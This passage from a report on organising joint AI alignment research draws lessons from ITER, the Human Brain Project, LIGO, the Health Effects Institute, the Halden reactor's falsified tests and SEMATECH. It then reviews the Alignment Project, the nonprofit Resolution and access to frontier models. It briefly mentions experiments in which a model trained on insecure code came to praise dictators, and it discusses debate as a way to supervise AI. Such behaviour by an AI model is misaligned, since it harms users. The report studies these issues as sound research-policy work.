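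In February 2014 the ITER Council, which represents the members, unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014). In March 2015 it appointed Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, and endorsed an action plan. The members gave Bigot more authority over technical decisions. They also gave him a reserve fund to pay for design changes, which addressed the problem of one member paying for another's benefit. The heads of the domestic agencies joined him on a board that met regularly to settle disputes.

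Bigot could not change how the members had divided the work. By the end of 2013, ITER had already signed 88.4 percent of its supply agreements by value. Late reforms can speed up a project's decisions, but they usually cannot reduce the number of interfaces.

In 2016 ITER moved its first plasma to 2025 and full fusion experiments to 2035. Construction went faster for several years. Then engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield, and found that the edges of vessel sections from South Korea did not match the design closely enough to weld as planned. In early 2022 France's nuclear regulator halted assembly of the reactor's core. ITER's 2024 schedule starts research in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039, and adds about €5 billion to the cost.

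The pandemic caused some of this delay, and a first-of-its-kind reactor would probably have run late under any management. The size of the overrun is uncertain because, under the in-kind system, each member records its spending in its own national accounts, at its own prices. Estimates of the total cost have ranged from about €20 billion to $65 billion. The US Department of Energy suggested the higher figure in 2018, and ITER disputed it.

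In-kind contributions worked for CERN's detectors, where the institutes that built the parts also wanted to use the finished machine. An alignment consortium could face ITER's problems if three governments each promised a third of a system for testing AI models. It would be safer for each government to supply a whole tool that works on its own.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose two ten-year research programs as "flagships", each with an advertised budget of €1 billion. One would develop graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon. The other, the Human Brain Project, grew out of the neuroscientist Henry Markram's plan to simulate a whole human brain on a computer.

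The European Commission intended to provide only about half of the Human Brain Project's money. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explain that most of the rest depended on researchers winning grants from other funders, such as their own governments, and then being selected by the project's managers. The project therefore needed the goodwill of scientists it did not employ.

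A three-member executive committee nevertheless controlled the project, and two of its members were professors at the Swiss university that coordinated it. Frégnac, who took part in the early phase, adds in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that the project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start, before it had consolidated its scientific network.

Leading centers of theoretical neuroscience in Germany and London had quit before the project began, after a conflict with Markram over its plan. In 2014 the executive committee decided to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making. The decision removed 18 laboratories and set off a public crisis. On July 7 more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), demanding an independent review of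 the science and the management and threatening to boycott the partner projects that were supposed to supply half the budget. More than 800 people eventually signed it.

Markram told Nature (*Row hits flagship brain plan*) that the criticisms were a minority view among the project's participants. Many neuroscientists outside the project, however, did not accept its main goal. Frégnac and Laurent argued that researchers lacked a detailed map of the connections between neurons and any precise hypothesis for a giant simulation to test. Supporters replied that biologists had also opposed the genome project at first, but Frégnac and Laurent answered that it had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems. Early opposition is a poor predictor of failure, but founders can ask whether critics object to a goal's cost or doubt that anyone could tell when the project had reached it.

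The project's board asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research center in Germany, to mediate. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015) reports that all but two of his 27 committee members largely agreed with the critics. In March 2015 the majority recommended limiting the project to fewer goals, ones it could reach in the time available, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and holding open competitions for outside groups. They also wanted the project to describe its aims honestly, because it had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and curing its diseases.

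The board had already dissolved the executive committee that February and given its powers to a 22-member governing board. It brought back cognitive neuroscience and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for money every two years. It also set aside €8.9 million over two years for four new projects chosen in a more open competition.

Observers disagree about how far the science changed. In *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* (Science|Business, 2015), Peter Dayan, a member of the mediation committee, said the project had adopted much of the advice on governance but only a small to modest part of the advice on science. Governance is easier to change than a research plan on which hundreds of people's jobs depend. After the project ended, a panel assessed it for the Commission and concluded in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa,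 Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) that it had responded in full. Both may be partly right, since Dayan spoke a few months after the mediation report and the project changed its research further from 2018 on.

The project ended in September 2023 after receiving €607 million, including €406 million from the EU (Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*). It produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and EBRAINS, a set of shared data and software with about 8,500 returning users, but it did not simulate a whole brain. Its models of individual patients' brains led to a trial in epilepsy surgery with 356 patients. The Commission at first refused €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then granted it in January 2024.

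Pipa and colleagues, whose panel followed the project for a decade on behalf of its main funder, consider it a success that changed its field. Frégnac, a longtime critic, calls the results disappointing for the money and told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". Neither side is neutral, and nobody has calculated what the same money would have produced as ordinary grants.

The Human Brain Project's publication rate more than doubled, but this does not show that its reorganization worked. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports 370 publications in the 30 months to March 2016, or about 12 a month, and 704 in the next 24 months, or about 29 a month. New programs publish little at first under any management, as the American tobacco research centers did, so the rate might have risen anyway.

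The Graphene Flagship had the same funder, starting date and nominal budget as the Human Brain Project. It put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board and caused little controversy. Frégnac reports that it delivered 60 to 70 percent of the applications it had promised. Its goal was also much easier to agree on, because graphene researchers were developing a known material for industry. We therefore cannot tell how much of its success came from better governance and how much from a clearer goal.

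Theil mainly blames the Commission's secretive way of choosing projects. In the United States, President Obama's BRAIN Initiative met similar skepticism in 2013. The National Institute of Mental Health responded by pausing the initiative for a year while 15 experts held public workshops. The resulting program paid many competing teams to develop tools for observing and stimulating the brain, without committing them to a single theory. Before hiring anyone, an alignment effort could cheaply copy this procedure to learn whether the field accepted its goal.

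### LIGO

Gravitational waves are ripples in space produced by violent events such as black hole collisions. LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam down two perpendicular four-kilometer arms and measuring tiny differences in their lengths. It has one observatory in Washington State and another in Louisiana, so physicists can discard a disturbance that affects only one site.

The LIGO gravitational-wave project began in the 1980s as a partnership between Caltech and MIT. Ronald Drever and Kip Thorne of Caltech and Rainer Weiss of MIT led it jointly and often could not agree. Drever liked to keep improving a design, while Weiss wanted to plan the full-size observatories. Reviewers for NSF, which funded the project, recommended a single director, and in 1987 Caltech appointed its former provost, Rochus Vogt.

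As sole director with full authority, Vogt ended the project's indecision, unified the design and won the first construction money from Congress in 1991. But he kept the team small, disliked outside supervision and fell out with Drever, whom he removed from the project in 1992. NSF's reviewers doubted that the team had a credible plan for building something so large, and in 1993 NSF froze spending.

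In early 1994 the particle physicist Barry Barish replaced Vogt. Barish had been leading the design of a detector for the Super Collider, which Congress had canceled a few months earlier, and he hired some of its experienced staff. His team wrote a detailed schedule and a budget about 40 percent higher than the previous proposal's. Asking for more money was risky for a project on its last chance, but NSF approved the plan that year.

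Barish also planned the observatories in two stages. The first instruments would use technology the team already understood, and might not be sensitive enough to detect anything. The buildings and vacuum tubes, which cost the most, would be good enough to house better instruments later. LIGO could therefore build on a fixed schedule while researchers elsewhere kept exploring.

In 1997 Barish split LIGO into two organizations. The LIGO Laboratory, run by Caltech and MIT, would build and operate the observatories. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration, open to researchers from other institutions, would analyze the data and develop future instruments. Groups joined the collaboration by signing an agreement on the work they would do, and members shared data and authorship. Weiss became the collaboration's first elected spokesperson. The split kept construction under one manager and gave outsiders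 a say in the science.

LIGO's first instruments searched from 2002 to 2010 and found no gravitational waves. In that time, a few members of the collaboration secretly added a fake signal to the data to test the analysts, who found it and wrote a paper before learning that it was not real. NSF paid for more sensitive instruments, and on September 14, 2015, both observatories recorded waves from two merging black holes. Weiss, Barish and Thorne shared the Nobel Prize in 2017.

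LIGO is good evidence about management because its management changed in 1994 while its goal, funder, universities, sites and most of its founders stayed the same. If it suddenly did better after the change, most of the usual alternative explanations don't apply. A comparison between LIGO and the Human Brain Project is harder to interpret because the two also differ in field, funder, budget and goal.

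The change of director may not fully explain LIGO's improvement. Barish had more money than Vogt and could hire trained people from the canceled Super Collider. Organizations also tend to replace leaders after their worst years. Suppose a project completes 50 tasks in an average year, and its funder fires the director after an unlucky year with only 30. The next year it will probably complete about 50, even if the new director makes no difference. Luck is less likely to explain LIGO's improvement, because the project had struggled for several years under two kinds of leadership and then finished building its observatories by 1999. The detection of gravitational waves is weaker evidence that the change helped, since it came 21 years afterward and depended on much better instruments.

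### Leadership, membership rules and goals

How each project fared after replacing its leaders is a rough guide to the source of its problems. LIGO's new director kept the goal and most of the founders, and construction went ahead, so leadership was probably the main problem. The Super Collider's managers also made improvements in 1992, but a better director could not have given the project foreign partners or protected it from annual funding votes.

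ITER has had three directors since 2010, and it is still late. Madia's team was right to criticize the leadership, but the membership rules weakened any director by letting each member keep control of its own money and suppliers. Governments tend to negotiate these rules early, when they care most about getting a fair share of the contracts and the engineers who will work under the rules may not have been hired yet.

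New leaders at the Human Brain Project ended the open revolt but did not win general agreement on the science. The original leaders had made the crisis worse by expelling critics, and the coordinating university's central role added to suspicion. But the deeper problem was that much of the field considered the project's goal premature. The project recovered best where it turned to products, such as its brain atlas, that neuroscientists wanted whether or not they believed in simulating a brain.

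An alignment effort that committed all its members to one theory would risk a similar revolt. Building shared tools and providing model access would be a safer common goal. The effort could also divide its work as LIGO does, with a laboratory that keeps the shared systems running on schedule and an open collaboration that decides what to study with them.

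## Case histories: safety research shared by competitors and governments

An alignment effort might include competing companies and the governments that regulate them. Some members would distrust their partners, and some would hope that the research found no problems. Three older efforts faced similar difficulties. The Health Effects Institute has studied the harm from vehicle emissions since 1980, with money from both the American regulator and the companies it regulates. From 1958, the Halden Reactor Project let regulators, fuel makers and power companies from many countries share a research reactor in Norway. SEMATECH, which rival American chipmakers founded in 1987, worked on manufacturing instead of safety, but economists have tried to measure its effect on its members' own research.

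### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute takes money from both the regulator and the industry, because a study of car exhaust is easy to dismiss if only one of them paid for it. In 2000 it typically received half its funds from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). The institute has an independent board and sets its own priorities. A Research Committee commissions studies and a separate Review Committee assesses the results, so the scientists who chose a project do not also evaluate it.

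In 1997 the institute took on a dispute over two studies by other researchers. Harvard's Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults put the difference at 17 percent. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across, and the EPA relied partly on the studies when it set new limits on these particles in 1997. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted to check the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

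In April 1997 a Harvard dean, James Ware, asked the institute to organize a reanalysis and offered it the original data. The American Cancer Society later did the same. The institute's board appointed nine experts to a panel to oversee the work. The board excluded anyone who had been affiliated with the two studies, but not people who had expressed opinions about the EPA's limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research. The panel included one member from each committee, so the committees were not completely separate.

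Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel considered whether applicants had done research to support one side, had worked closely with the original investigators or had helped write the EPA's summary of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Under a memorandum that everyone involved signed in March 1998, the original investigators kept ownership of the data, and Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterward. The original investigators answered questions and could publish comments beside the results, but they took no part in the analysis. The institute sought public comment on the team's plan before most of the work began.

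The report appeared in July 2000. Auditors found a few coding errors in the original records, which made no material difference. Repeating the original calculations gave an increase of 28 percent instead of 26 for the Six Cities Study, and 18 percent instead of 17 for the American Cancer Society study. Krewski's team then tried other analyses. Adding information on exercise, lung function and marital status changed the results little. But when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, the link between fine particles and deaths shrank substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, the link also weakened when the team included sulfur dioxide, which was itself associated with mortality.

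These results did not completely suit either side. The original numbers were sound, contrary to what some had hoped, but the EPA learned that other pollutants might be responsible for some of the harm attributed to fine particles.

Both sides had wanted a reanalysis, but not everyone accepted the conclusion. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, a paper from a free-market think tank, still dismissed the two studies because they showed only a "weak association". Arnett cited the original figures, which the reanalysis had reproduced, so the objection had shifted from Harvard's calculations to whether an increase of this size proved much. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, critics in Congress and at the EPA also attacked the study as "secret science" because the participants' data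 stayed confidential, and Harvard researchers later reaffirmed its findings. The third-party reanalysis did not satisfy critics who insisted on checking the data themselves.

The Health Effects Institute has also published corrections to its own research. In 2002, investigators at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in the statistical model used by most studies of how pollution and deaths vary over time, including a 90-city study that the institute had funded. The institute then published revised results for that study, with commentaries by its own panels.

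An AI company could offer access on similar terms when outsiders doubt its safety tests. A panel that the company did not choose would select the analysts, who would work in a secure facility. The company could comment on their report but not block it. This would catch errors and show how far a result depended on the analysts' choices. It would help less if the original tests had collected the wrong data. Krewski's team, likewise, could reanalyze the Harvard participants' records but could not follow a new group for 14 years.

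### The Halden Reactor Project

Engineers test whether nuclear fuel can withstand years of heat and radiation by putting rods fitted with instruments into a research reactor. Sharing one reactor spreads the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected to pay $2.85 million toward a $40 million program at Norway's Halden reactor from 2000 to 2002 (Travers (1999), in *NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2000-2002*). Norway, as host, covered about 35 percent of the joint program's cost, according to *The Halden Reactor Project* by the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), the Norwegian foundation that ran the reactor.

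In 1999 the Halden Reactor Project had 14 full members and 11 associates, from 21 countries. They included regulators, national laboratories, power companies and competing suppliers such as General Electric. Each country had one full member with a vote, and any number of associates could join, attend meetings and give their views (NRC's *Members of the Halden Reactor Project*). Full members and associates all paid and received every result of the joint program.

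The members agreed on a new program every three years. A technical group with representatives from every member suggested research and evaluated the results. A board of the full members approved the work and the budget each year. The project sent members about 50 reports a year and held three or four workshops, with a larger meeting about every 18 months. Regulators and the companies they regulated could therefore argue from the same evidence. Halden measured how fuel gradually loses its ability to conduct heat, for example, and the NRC used the results to update the software it uses to check companies' license applications.

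Halden also studied the people who run reactors. Its laboratory had a simulator based on a Finnish power plant and was adding French and Swedish ones in the late 1990s. Researchers there studied human error, alarms and control-room staffing, and the NRC used their findings in its guidance on control rooms.

Members could also buy private tests. The customer paid the whole cost and decided whether any other member would see the data.

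### Falsified tests at Halden

IFE closed the reactor in June 2018 because, as a self-owned foundation, it could not bear the financial risk of running it (NewsInEnglish.no). In spring 2019 it interviewed staff about the reorganization, which included moving old test results to a new database. Employees then reported possible misconduct in past projects, and IFE hired outside investigators.

The investigators examined eight private projects for seven customers in Japan, Canada, the United States and France, and found misconduct in five of them. IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* dates the misconduct to 1995–2003, but the Norwegian nuclear regulator, DSA, found that it lasted longer. In one Canadian project, IFE changed the direction of flow in the test equipment and left it that way from 1995 to 2016, according to DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024).

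IFE deceived its customers in two ways. Instruments in the reactor produced electrical signals, which IFE's software converted into temperatures and pressures. In some projects, someone added a step that ordinary users of the software could not see. It adjusted the signals before the conversion so that the results matched the conditions the customer had ordered. In other projects, IFE changed the equipment without telling the customer.

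The best-documented case involves the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American organization that does research for power companies. EPRI wanted to know what happens when water seeps into a fuel rod through a tiny crack. IFE was supposed to let the water in through valves no more than 50 millimeters from the fuel, but the valve in the first test failed within weeks. For the next test, IFE used ordinary valves about 16 meters away, outside the reactor, and the investigators concluded that the setup no longer resembled a real leak. They also alleged that IFE kept two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing what it had built (Ramsdal (2022), in *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA*).

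The investigators traced the misconduct mainly to IFE's poor finances in the early 1990s and its dependence on income from private customers. DSA found that some managers had taken part in it or known about it. IFE's director told Norwegian television that "what was reported to customers is not what the tests actually showed" (Bellona, 2020).

Regulators needed to know whether anyone had relied on the false results, but only the customers knew how they had used them. Three of the four affected customers told IFE that there were no safety consequences, because they had not used the results or the results had mattered little. The fourth had not answered when DSA finished its report in October 2024. Neither IFE nor the regulators would name EPRI, one of the customers. Ramsdal, a journalist, identified it from a document that the NRC had released with the customer's name blacked out but the test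 numbers left in. He traced the numbers to EPRI's website, where EPRI was still selling, for $95,000, a report that referred to one of the tests. Norway's economic-crime authority refused to investigate, mainly because most of the events were probably too old to prosecute (IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*).

Spot checks, documents and interviews turned up no evidence of misconduct in the joint program. The investigators attributed this to the member countries sharing all of its results. This is plausible but unproven. The members received converted data, so they might not have noticed a hidden adjustment either. The private contracts also gave IFE a stronger motive to cheat, because it stood to lose money if it missed a customer's specifications. IFE's later statement that the joint program had no irregularities goes further than spot checks can support.

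Relying on a single facility is risky because customers who cannot repeat a test elsewhere have to trust the laboratory, and misconduct may go undetected. In this case, it came to light only after the experiments had ended and employees spoke up. Members of an alignment effort that tested models at one center could reduce this risk by using random cross-checks like the genome project's, provided the center had to hand over its raw records.

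The other risk is closure, and the members lost the reactor when one foundation could no longer afford it. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project* reports that the fuel program moved its remaining tests to a Swedish laboratory, but transport delays postponed some of the work until 2025. For new experiments, the agency set up a framework in which each experiment has its own facility, funders and agreement. The human-factors research did not need a reactor and continued as a separate project from 2021.

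### SEMATECH

After losing much of their market to Japanese companies in the early 1980s, American chipmakers formed SEMATECH in August 1987 to improve manufacturing methods. The Defense Department agreed to pay up to half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. It soon had 14 member companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales paid 2 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for one with $3 billion. Some small companies said they could not afford to join.

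Rivals do not want to give one another the methods that make their factories cheaper to run. Flamm and Wang write in *SEMATECH Revisited* that SEMATECH's members paid for common projects but kept competing through internal research that they tried to shield from others. Most research stayed inside the companies. In 1991 six members together spent about $2.2 billion on research, while SEMATECH's whole budget was $233 million.

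All the members, however, bought machines from the same kind of supplier. If SEMATECH helped a supplier build a better machine, every member gained and none had to reveal how it ran its factory. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. The consortium also supported common standards for how machines connect, and about 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years (*Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*).

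Three members left over this change in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips in order to give money to equipment companies. The change also made it harder to keep the benefits for members. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling equipment developed with SEMATECH's help to nonmembers. Suppliers and nonmembers objected, and SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991, though its members could still order new equipment first.

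Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH made its members spend more or less on research. Members would spend more if the consortium committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to others, and less if it let them share work they had all been doing separately. For example, if 14 companies each spent $5 million testing the same machine, replacing those tests with a single shared $5 million test would save $65 million.

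Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, six of which had been members of SEMATECH. Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterward, while nonmembers' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Because new companies might account for some of the nonmembers' larger rise, Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership then appeared to lower research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year based on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. They concluded that SEMATECH mainly reduced duplication, which companies have reason to do without a subsidy.

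Flamm and Wang found serious errors when they tried to reproduce these results. The published table had mixed up spending relative to sales with spending relative to assets, and one estimated reduction should have been 0.01 percentage points, not 1.04. The estimate that gave more weight to larger companies was still a reduction of about 1.5 points. At least 12 of the 71 companies did not make chips. Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable companies, added others and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still suggested that members spent somewhat less, but the estimates were imprecise and changed with the method.

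They also questioned what lower research spending would show. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of basic research and $20 million of their own development to make a product that will earn each of them $70 million. Neither will start alone. If they split the basic research, each spends $50 million and makes a profit, so sharing increases research. But companies can also respond to a subsidized consortium by cutting useful work of their own. If members of a joint alignment research program cut their safety budgets, its funder would face the same ambiguity and would have to find out which projects they had dropped.

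Flamm and Wang's best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. SEMATECH turned away Japanese-owned companies in 1988, but by 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, and five of its 13 members were foreign.

### Antitrust law and joint research

American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up markets, and companies that break it can owe three times the damage they cause. Before 1984, a company considering joint research with its rivals had to worry that a court would treat the project as a conspiracy. The National Cooperative Research Act of that year reduced this risk. It requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically, and a venture that notifies the government in time normally owes only the actual damage plus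 legal costs.

The Act does not protect members who use meetings about research to agree on prices, or to exchange sales and cost figures that the research does not require. SEMATECH avoided such agreements. It did not design, make or sell chips, and did not limit its members' own research. The Act also does not clearly protect an agreement among rivals to slow development, which chatbot subscribers accused four AI companies of making in 2026.

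### Control over money, questions and results

The three efforts gave their funders very different amounts of control. Halden's private tests differed so much from its joint program that the table lists them separately.

| | Health Effects Institute | Halden joint program | Halden private tests | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EPA and industry, half each | All members, with Norway paying about 35 percent | One customer | Member companies, with up to half from the government until 1996 |
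| Who chooses the questions | The institute | Voting members, with advice from others | The customer | Member companies |
| Who checks the results | A separate review committee | Members' technical experts | The customer | Members, by using the equipment |
| Who may publish bad news | The institute, without its funders' approval | The members receive all the data | The customer decides | Members receive results first |

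SEMATECH's members could safely choose the questions and check the results themselves, because a company that installs a faulty machine loses money and so wants to know about the fault. A company that sells a dangerous product may prefer not to know about the danger, and may benefit from a study that wrongly finds the product safe. The Health Effects Institute is the better model for research on whether a product is dangerous. Neither the EPA nor the companies that support the institute reviewed its 2000 report, and before anyone knew the findings, the institute had promised to publish all of them.

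Independence from funders would not have prevented the misconduct at Halden, where the customers wanted accurate data and the laboratory falsified it. An alignment effort needs both a separate review committee, which helps protect against pressure from funders, and reviewers with access to the original records, such as the sample that auditors checked in the Harvard reanalysis, to protect against falsification.

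Such checks can be slow. More than three years passed between Harvard's request and the institute's report, including 11 months before the parties signed a data agreement. In that time, a company might replace a disputed AI model several times. A permanent alignment institute could save much of that time by negotiating access and appointing reviewers before a dispute began.

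## How joint alignment research has fared so far

Alignment researchers have a shared fund, a large new nonprofit, some cooperation between rival AI companies and a network of government institutes. These efforts are too new to judge by their results, since the fund announced its first grants in February 2026 and the nonprofit opened that June. They do show whether partners paid, whether the right people joined and how well early plans held up.

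### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with just over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Applicants had six weeks to submit proposals. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* then gave the institute one week to pick a shortlist, so staff would have had to read more than 100 proposals a day to meet the deadline. Shortlisted teams had four weeks to finish a full application with the help of a research sponsor, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications.

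The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more proposals and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. Applicants came from 42 countries and winners from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The strongest groups may be concentrated in those eight countries, or applicants there may be better at writing this kind of proposal.

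Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that the fund had received about 100 very promising proposals and was £13 million to £17 million short, which implies that it needed roughly £28 million to £32 million. New partners then raised the total to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The 41 shortlisted teams that got no grant may have missed out because the fund lacked money or because reviewers preferred other proposals.

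Because the grantees work separately, funders could join without agreeing on much, and a partner could spend its share at home. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, supports four Canadian projects with $165,000 each for one year and may extend them for a second. ITER's members also wanted to spend at home, but their parts had to fit into one machine, while the Canadian projects don't have to fit together.

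AI developers now help pay for research on AI's dangers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process. That is credible for this round, because reviewers had already vetted the proposals. It would be harder to guarantee in a later round, when the institute might hope for more money from OpenAI.

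OpenAI also said it would fund outside teams it could not direct so that they would test different assumptions, in case today's dominant methods stop working on more capable systems.

In February 2026, the government promised a second round that summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect one. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

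Irving and several colleagues on the institute's alignment team had left in the meantime to start a new organization, but the timing does not show that one event caused the other. Irving said he left for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. In October, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* still listed a post on its alignment team, so the institute had not abandoned the subject. A budget decision or a change in grant policy would fit the known facts as well as the departures do.

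Whatever the reason, the change affects researchers outside the field, whom the project most wanted to attract. An economist who spent the spring preparing an alignment proposal for the summer would have had to find another funder or go back to economics. Someone with a permanent job in another field is unlikely to leave it for a fund that may run only once.

### Resolution

Resolution, which Irving helped found, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its other founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses the mathematics of learning to study how AI models acquire their behavior. The nonprofit has its main office in Berkeley and staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and it plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Before anyone trains such a system, they want strong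 reasons to believe that good behavior in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test.

The founders argue that one large organization can do this better than several small ones because different lines of research can fill one another's gaps. For example, some researchers hope to supervise advanced AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Game theorists might prove that honesty is the best strategy in such a debate, but the proof would be useless if ordinary training never led a model to that strategy. Researchers who study how models learn could find out whether it does. If these groups worked in separate organizations and exchanged ideas every six months, they would have only six exchanges in three years.

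The evidence on proximity partly supports this plan. Paris laboratories that became neighbors started working together, but their joint papers took two years or more to start appearing, which may be too late for people who expect superintelligence in two or three. Resolution has an advantage over strangers in a shared building because the AISI and Timaeus teams had worked together before they joined forces. Researchers who had worked together before lost less output when they combined disciplines.

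Resolution has chosen a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors will have substantial control over their own area's direction, culture and hiring. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the initial areas include learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) and philosophy. He said the areas need not be the same size and that success in one or two might be enough.

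The directors all report to Irving, so their independence depends on his restraint. He told an interviewer that he would not put everything into one approach even if time looked very short. His reasons were that extra money brings diminishing returns within any one area, that people will probably still disagree about how much time is left, and that staff need to know they will not suddenly lose their jobs because someone else's idea looks better. These are good reasons, but they reflect one leader's intentions, whereas CERN's member states have their rights in a treaty.

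Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project's 60 projects share £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Resolution's base grant is about three times that amount.

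The $52 million in funding comes with conditions that reward growth instead of findings. This may be sensible, since a funder could not judge alignment findings within a year or two, and demanding quick results would discourage risky work. But the conditions also give Resolution a reason to hire quickly when it might do better to wait for the right person. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, so if its priorities change, every research area will suffer at once, however independent the directors are. Resolution hopes to raise much larger sums from several sources once it can show progress.

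Resolution's founders also acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers may worsen the field's shortage of people who can lead new organizations. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it could also reduce opportunities for newcomers. The grant includes a small budget for funding outside research, and the founders say they will encourage donors to support smaller groups too.

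This risk affects how much the new organization adds. If it hires 40 people, and 30 of them already worked on alignment and were about as productive in their old jobs, the field gains only ten researchers. Some of Resolution's first staff did come from existing groups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, by early August it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff. AISI may have trouble replacing the people it lost. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones.

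Resolution showed in its first few months that it could raise money and recruit. It will take years to find out whether it can do better research than its parts did separately. Irving wants it to publish obstacles as readily as successes, and he points out that complexity theorists celebrate proofs that a method cannot work. Outsiders could check fairly soon whether Resolution is publishing obstacles by counting how many of its first papers report that something failed.

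Some critics doubt that any such organization could succeed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement. They mainly disagree about how hard the problem is, which comparing organizations cannot settle.

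### Access to frontier models

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of their work requires access to frontier models, the most advanced AI models. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he calls this "a bad take". Some work, such as full-scale training experiments or studies that require full access to the newest model's internals, does go most smoothly inside a company. But he thinks company researchers too easily treat this work as the part that matters, and that groupthink narrows what they try.

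OpenAI divides the work similarly. It says companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders are often as well placed to do conceptual and theoretical work. This division suits OpenAI, which keeps control of access to its models, but Irving reached a similar view after leaving the industry.

Outsiders can also learn a lot from small models that anyone can download. In one series of experiments that Irving mentions, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it also began to express admiration for dictators. Some of this work used only open models and cost little. The effects might change in far more capable systems, and outsiders would then need access to those systems to study them.

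Resolution expects access to the strongest models to become harder. It thinks companies will keep some of them from the public for long periods and refuse to share them with outside groups that lack good security. Companies may not always be the only ones deciding who gets access. The need for security favors large organizations because its fixed costs are high. If a secure facility cost $5 million a year, that would be $625,000 per person for a group of eight, but $62,500 per person for an organization of 80.

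Strict security also makes cooperation harder. Resolution would like to share its automated research tools with smaller groups, but it says it does not know how this would fit with the rules for using a company's unreleased model. In a consortium, only a few members might be able to see the most important evidence.

Government institutes offer another route to top models, and AISI advertises priority access for its own staff. The Alignment Project could offer its grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models, which are useful but do not let them look inside a frontier model or repeat its training.

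### Competing companies

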